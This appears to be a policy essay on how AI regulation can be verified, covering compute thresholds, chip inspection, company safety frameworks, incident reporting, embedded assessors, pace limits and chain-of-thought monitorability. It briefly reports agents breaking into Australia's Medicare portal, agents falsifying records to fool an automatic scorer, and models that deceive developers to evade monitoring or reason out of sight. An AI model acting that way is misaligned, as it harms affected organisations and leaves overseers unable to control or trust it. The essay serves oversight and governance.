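A rule about AI works only if somebody can observe whether developers follow it. In 2026, developers took up to seven months to notice what their own agents had done, so a regulator who relies on them can't expect to know much sooner. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem by choosing different things to observe. Some rules measure the computing used to build a model, while others require developers to look for dangerous abilities. Newer proposals would limit how fast developers advance or require them to keep their models easy to monitor.

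### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (individual additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

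For an ordinary language model, anyone who knows its size and the amount of training text can estimate the number of operations in pretraining:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, one seventeenth of the European threshold.

Computing is much easier to observe than capability because it takes physical equipment. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26. A developer with 30,000 of them could finish in 96 days, but would need a large building and around 40 megawatts of electricity. An inspector can count chips and read a power meter without knowing anything about prompts or scaffolds. Before training starts, when there is no model to test, the developer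 also knows roughly how much computing it will use.

However, the number of operations is only loosely related to what the finished model can do, and the relationship changes every year. If the gains from better data and better methods multiply, Patel and Han's estimates imply that training became about 44 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in less than four years. Their experiments were small, and the rate at the frontier may be quite different, but any steady improvement eventually brings a dangerous ability below a fixed threshold.

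Improvements made after initial training further weaken the link between training compute and capability. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its compute total, which is sensible given how much ability reinforcement learning added to OpenAI's models at nearly constant loss. Its definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data with another model, or to improve a model's performance after training without changing its weights.

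Both laws let officials make adjustments. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether people outside a company could verify whether it is covered. SB 53 also reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This keeps small companies exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a very capable model efficiently.

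A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers to regulate, though it is a poor test of whether a model is safe. The European and Californian laws use it to decide which developers to regulate. A model that exceeds the threshold is still legal, but its developer has to look harder for risks.

### Checking a training run through its chips

Developers currently report their own computing use. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) described how governments could verify these reports, even if a developer or a rival country wanted to cheat. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show an inspector how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a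 large unregistered supply.

Inspectors could detect a large training run by examining a small random sample of chips, because the run leaves traces on thousands of them. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer secretly uses 30,000 for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. But sampling registered chips can't detect a run that uses only unregistered ones.

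It has also become harder to define what inspectors should look for. When Shavit wrote, most of the computing behind a frontier model went into pretraining, which looks different from serving customers. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model on practice tasks, which can look a lot like ordinary use. An inspector would need to know whether the developer later used the results to update the weights.

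Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a broader system in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, with six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Someone who evaded one method would still have to evade the others. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, so a government that signed an agreement now would have to rely mainly on people, records and inspections.

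All of this would establish how much training took place and perhaps which rules it followed, but someone would still have to test the resulting model to learn whether it can hack a bank.

### Danger levels that companies set

Most rules about dangerous capabilities grew out of policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these policies, traces them to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later, though only 12 had published by the time of the comparison. A typical policy names several kinds of severe harm, describes the level of ability at which a model could contribute to each, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place by the time a model reaches that level.

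Such a policy fails if the company discovers too late that a model has reached the level. Two early policies tried to prevent this by fixing how often to test. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, which partly addresses the efficiency problem. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for tests after a fourfold increase or six months of progress in fine-tuning. Those intervals were reasonable at the time, but the time horizon METR measures now more than triples in six months.

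Some policies also depend on prediction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development, before any release, for models that have "reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article about the security of internal models, quotes this passage and treats it as an exception among company policies. The requirement is a good one because it also covers models in internal use. But forecasts of dangerous abilities are unreliable, so OpenAI also needs a rule for uncertain forecasts. If it waits for a confident forecast, the model may reach Critical capability first.

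### What the laws add

SB 53 turns much of this voluntary system into law but leaves developers to set the danger levels. A large developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds, tests, use of outside assessors and response to incidents, and must then follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

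The law already applies. Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and most of its requirements are scheduled to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

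The European Commission supervises the largest models through its AI Office. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Most leading American developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The Code is more specific than SB 53 about when to test, but both let developers choose the exact times.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
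|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who sets the danger levels | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| Testing during development | No fixed interval | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as an amount of computing |
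| Regular updates | Framework reviewed at least yearly | Report on the most capable models normally updated at least every six months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A yearly review may be enough for the framework, which mostly describes procedures, but yearly testing would be far too infrequent. Neither text stops a developer from testing more often, but both leave it to the developer to recognize that it should.

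SB 53 covers internal deployment better than most earlier rules. The frameworks it requires developers to write must address the risk that a model used internally could evade oversight, and a developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. But it must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model used only internally may never have one.

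The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and its preamble exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes. The Code partly makes up for this because its signatories agree to assess risk throughout development. There is still a gap for models that developers never intend to sell, which are a more realistic case now that companies use their strongest models to build the next ones.

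SB 53 sets no minimum coverage for internal monitoring. A company could satisfy the law's wording by accurately describing how it monitors 10% of its agents' activity. The law also forbids a company from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own safety framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a coverage figure would therefore have a legal reason to report it accurately, and a regulator with access to the logs could check it.

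### Incidents that the law would miss

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. A risk is "catastrophic" under the law if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

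The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and published accounts describe no deception of OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. Some agents tried to falsify records, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Regulators could learn the most from near misses like these, with the least harm done. Singer and colleagues say California will need better reporting of serious incidents, among other improvements.

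The deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors poorly has fewer incidents to report. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 15 under New York's 72-hour deadline and by August 27 under California's 15-day deadline. Its email of September 10 came two weeks after the later date. Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

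From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without company names. The totals would be much more informative if companies also had to report how much agent activity they had and what share of it they monitored.

### Governments and outside assessors

A government can check a company's tests only if it has both the legal power and the staff. The UK has built expertise at AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel a company to share a model. It relies on goodwill, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. AISI's early access to the strongest models has also come under threat.

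The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code worried about whether it could use them. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, they praised its staff but warned that there were few of them. They also thought the Commission lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier, and that slow recruitment would send specialists to organizations like AISI.

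Outside assessors who work inside the company could supply some of the missing expertise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies committed in September to giving such assessors access to training, evaluation and deployment similar to that of employees. OpenAI's pilot with four organisations is an early version of this arrangement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and the model's alignment. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent problems.

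This suits the evidence better than a test just before release. An assessor with access to the logs could compare a company's claimed coverage with the real figure, or ask why staff had dismissed an alarm. Apollo proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, which should make vague assurances harder to give. For example, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose testing the claim that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs inside the company but outside its developer's control.

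The weakness of this arrangement is that companies still choose the assessors and decide whether to let them in. Apollo warns that it may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, and the usual remedies are legal duties, independence rules and penalties for concealment. Voluntary embedding has none of these yet. A law could require embedding, but someone would still have to decide what happens when the assessors object.

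### Limits on the pace of development

In the autumn of 2026, company leaders went further and proposed slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants voluntary policies like the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated "safety bars" that developers must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

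On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure. Amodei announced Anthropic's steps the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

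An outsider could verify some of these promises much more easily than others:

| Promise | What an outsider would need to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | The company's public products | Very little |
| A delay to the next pretraining run | Records of what the company's chips were doing | The chips stay busy with other work |
| A 14-day wait before using a model for capabilities research | Logs of who used the model, and for what | Safety research and capabilities research overlap |
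| A limit on perplexity | The right checkpoint, tested on text it has never seen | Later training and tools can add ability at the same loss |
| A limit relative to human ability | Strong tests and fair comparisons with people | A low score may reflect weak testing |

The easiest promise to verify isn't necessarily the most useful. A halt to general release, for example, doesn't cover models that only a company's staff use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and everybody else's work continue during the delay.

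A shared limit would also require a list of every model it covers. Otherwise, a company could report an accurate perplexity figure for one model while training a stronger one it hasn't disclosed. The auditor would need to check the listed models against the company's total computing use, for example by asking it to account for every large block of chip time. This is probably the best use of compute monitoring in these proposals, because chip records could reveal that an undisclosed model exists, even though they can't show how capable it is.

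Pachocki's safety bars raise a harder problem because a developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards work. A developer could easily demonstrate a system that halts a model within 35 seconds. Showing that alignment training has worked is more difficult. OpenAI mainly checks this by monitoring the chain of thought, which Pachocki acknowledges the company can rely on less and less. He expects general AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If regulators adopted his bars, a developer whose models became harder to monitor would have to slow down even if nothing had gone wrong.

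### A duty to keep models monitorable

Requiring developers to preserve the evidence would be more direct. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise.

Courts often need to know what someone intended. When a person takes files from a computer, the law may treat a mistake very differently from theft, and the person's emails or messages can show which it was. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to those messages is often its chain of thought, but an agent that plans without writing out its reasoning leaves no such record.

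Liability could depend less on agents' reasoning if developers had to pay for damage their agents caused, whatever the agents intended. But somebody would still have to connect the damage to an agent, and some of the organisations affected in 2026 hadn't noticed a break-in. A duty to keep accurate logs of agents' actions would help in every such case, and it would be much easier to enforce than a duty to keep agents' thinking readable.

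Laws on the chain of thought could regulate the training process, the measurements or the result. A process rule might forbid developers from grading written reasoning during training. An inspector would have to examine the training code to check compliance, and even developers can get this wrong, as OpenAI did when it graded reasoning by accident. Reasoning is also becoming harder to separate from other output. According to Pachocki, models now mix it with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so a ban on grading anything the model writes while it works would be unworkable.

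A measurement rule would require developers to run standard monitorability tests and publish the scores. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended in 2025 that developers include such results in the documents they publish with each model and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy it. OpenAI did much of this for Astra, and Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties behind monitorability in AISI's tests of unreleased models since May. Publishing the scores is a modest demand, and it would have revealed much earlier that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had strong control over its reasoning. The rule would prevent developers from concealing a decline in monitorability, though it wouldn't stop the decline itself.

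A minimum score would be stricter. For example, a rule might let a company give a model tools only if its monitors caught at least 95% of simulated attacks while flagging no more than 0.1% of innocent runs. The company could comply by improving the monitor, choosing a model that reasons more openly, or removing the tools. The rule would let engineers find the cheapest solution, but it would also give them a reason to train for the test, so an outside body would need to keep the attacks secret and replace them often.

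Regulators should be careful with rules that force companies to show a model's reasoning to everyone. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought. Pachocki said the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and a secondary one was to prevent rivals from copying the model. If customers could read every rude or alarming sentence, the company would have a strong incentive to train such sentences away. Giving auditors access under confidentiality rules would let outsiders check the reasoning without creating the same pressure.

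AISI wrote in October that it does not seek to mandate requirements, and that it hopes to develop best practice with companies that could later inform formal technical standards. This approach is slower than legislation, but premature rules could do damage. If a 2025 law had simply required readable reasoning, it might have encouraged developers to train models to produce tidy explanations, which could have made monitoring worse.

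### Treaties and observatories

A national law doesn't bind a developer in another country, so some proposals rely on a treaty. These proposals are usually compared to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its inspection goals partly on how long a country would need to turn material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

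The same principle would be useful for AI, but nobody knows the equivalent times. Unlike plutonium, whose physical properties can be measured and don't depend on software, a stored model can become more capable when someone adds tools or a few weeks of reinforcement learning. Copying a model also takes minutes and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds every registered copy can't be sure that no others exist.

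Yampolskiy's argument is a bigger problem for some treaties than for others. Suppose countries agreed never to train a model that could design a new virus. If nobody can predict the abilities of the next model, a country could break that agreement by accident, and nobody would know until after training. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would avoid this problem, because inspectors would check chips and power. But a run of the permitted size would produce a more capable model each year as training methods improved, so negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research into better methods.

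*The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (2023), by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, makes a less ambitious proposal for an international body that would keep a register of important AI systems, collect incident reports and publish regular assessments. It would not need the power to inspect anyone. It could notice that three countries had reported the same kind of AI misbehaviour, or that a developer's published scores had stopped fitting the general trend. But it would see only what companies and governments reported, and a country with a secret programme would be the least likely to report it.

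A network of state AI institutes has existed since 2024 and completed its first guidance on testing in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Common methods would help members compare results, but they wouldn't give any member the right to test a model in another country.

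China's participation would also depend on whether its leaders believed that the rules were about safety. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (底线思维, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, argues that a slowdown would keep the trailing country behind permanently, and that audits and mandatory standards would write the leader's position into law. It also objects that Pachocki admits monitoring is becoming less reliable yet proposes building an automated AI researcher to help solve the problem. Many Western critics would agree with that objection. The commentary advises China to keep its own pace while developing strengths in interpretability and verification. That could leave some room for cooperation on methods, even without an agreement to slow down.

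### Stopping, containing or leaving a margin

People who accept roughly the same limits on monitoring disagree about what to do, and some conclude that developers should stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The threshold for the ban is less than twice the computing used to train the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, and far below what current frontier models use. The draft would also restrict research that could make smaller runs dangerous.

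The argument for a ban is strongest if a single undetected failure could be irreversible, because then even a monitor that catches 99% of failures isn't good enough. But a ban would still require monitoring, of chips and researchers instead of models. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but a small team with a new idea and a few chips could escape notice. A ban would also give up the benefits of more capable systems, including the defensive tools that Pachocki considers the best argument for continuing to train them.

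Others would rely on controlling inputs and containing the model. If an agent has no route to the internet and no permission to change important files, its developer needs to know less about what it can do or intends. The boundary is easier to monitor than the model, because an attempt to open a forbidden connection is a definite event that ordinary security software can detect. But a developer can be wrong about where the boundary is, as the incidents of 2026 showed, so containment needs its own continuous checks. It also gets weaker as people give agents the access that makes them useful.

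Most current laws and company policies accept imperfect monitoring and try to leave a safety margin. The EU Code asks signatories to include one when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. We can estimate how large it would have to be for a capability that grows at a steady rate. If a time horizon of L would be dangerous, the developer should act when its tests show

L / (u × 2^((t + s) / d))

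where t is the time between tests, s is the time needed to put safeguards in place, d is the doubling time, and u is how much better tools or prompts could multiply the measured result.

Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 40-hour hacking tasks. Suppose also that better tools might double its measured time horizon, that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that safeguards take three months to build. A developer that tests every three months should start building safeguards when the measured horizon reaches about 6.3 hours. If it tested only once a year, it would have to start at about 1.1 hours. Continuous or at least frequent testing therefore lets a developer build more capable models before it has to act.

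The example also shows how quickly the positions can converge. METR already estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on its own tasks, which are mostly in software and don't measure the hacking ability in this example. If a comparable horizon applied to hacking, a developer using these assumptions should have acted long ago. Whether it should have added safeguards or stopped depends on how good the safeguards are, and therefore on how much the developer trusts its monitoring. Someone who thinks the doubling time could suddenly halve, or that tests might miss the ability completely, will want a safety margin so large that it amounts to a ban.

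Pachocki's proposal would let development continue as fast as confidence in safety allows. An outsider enforcing it would have to judge how much confidence is justified, mostly from evidence supplied by the company whose development could be slowed. Embedded assessors, secret test sets and independent records of computing use could each make that judgment less dependent on the company's word, but none currently has the legal backing to halt a training run.
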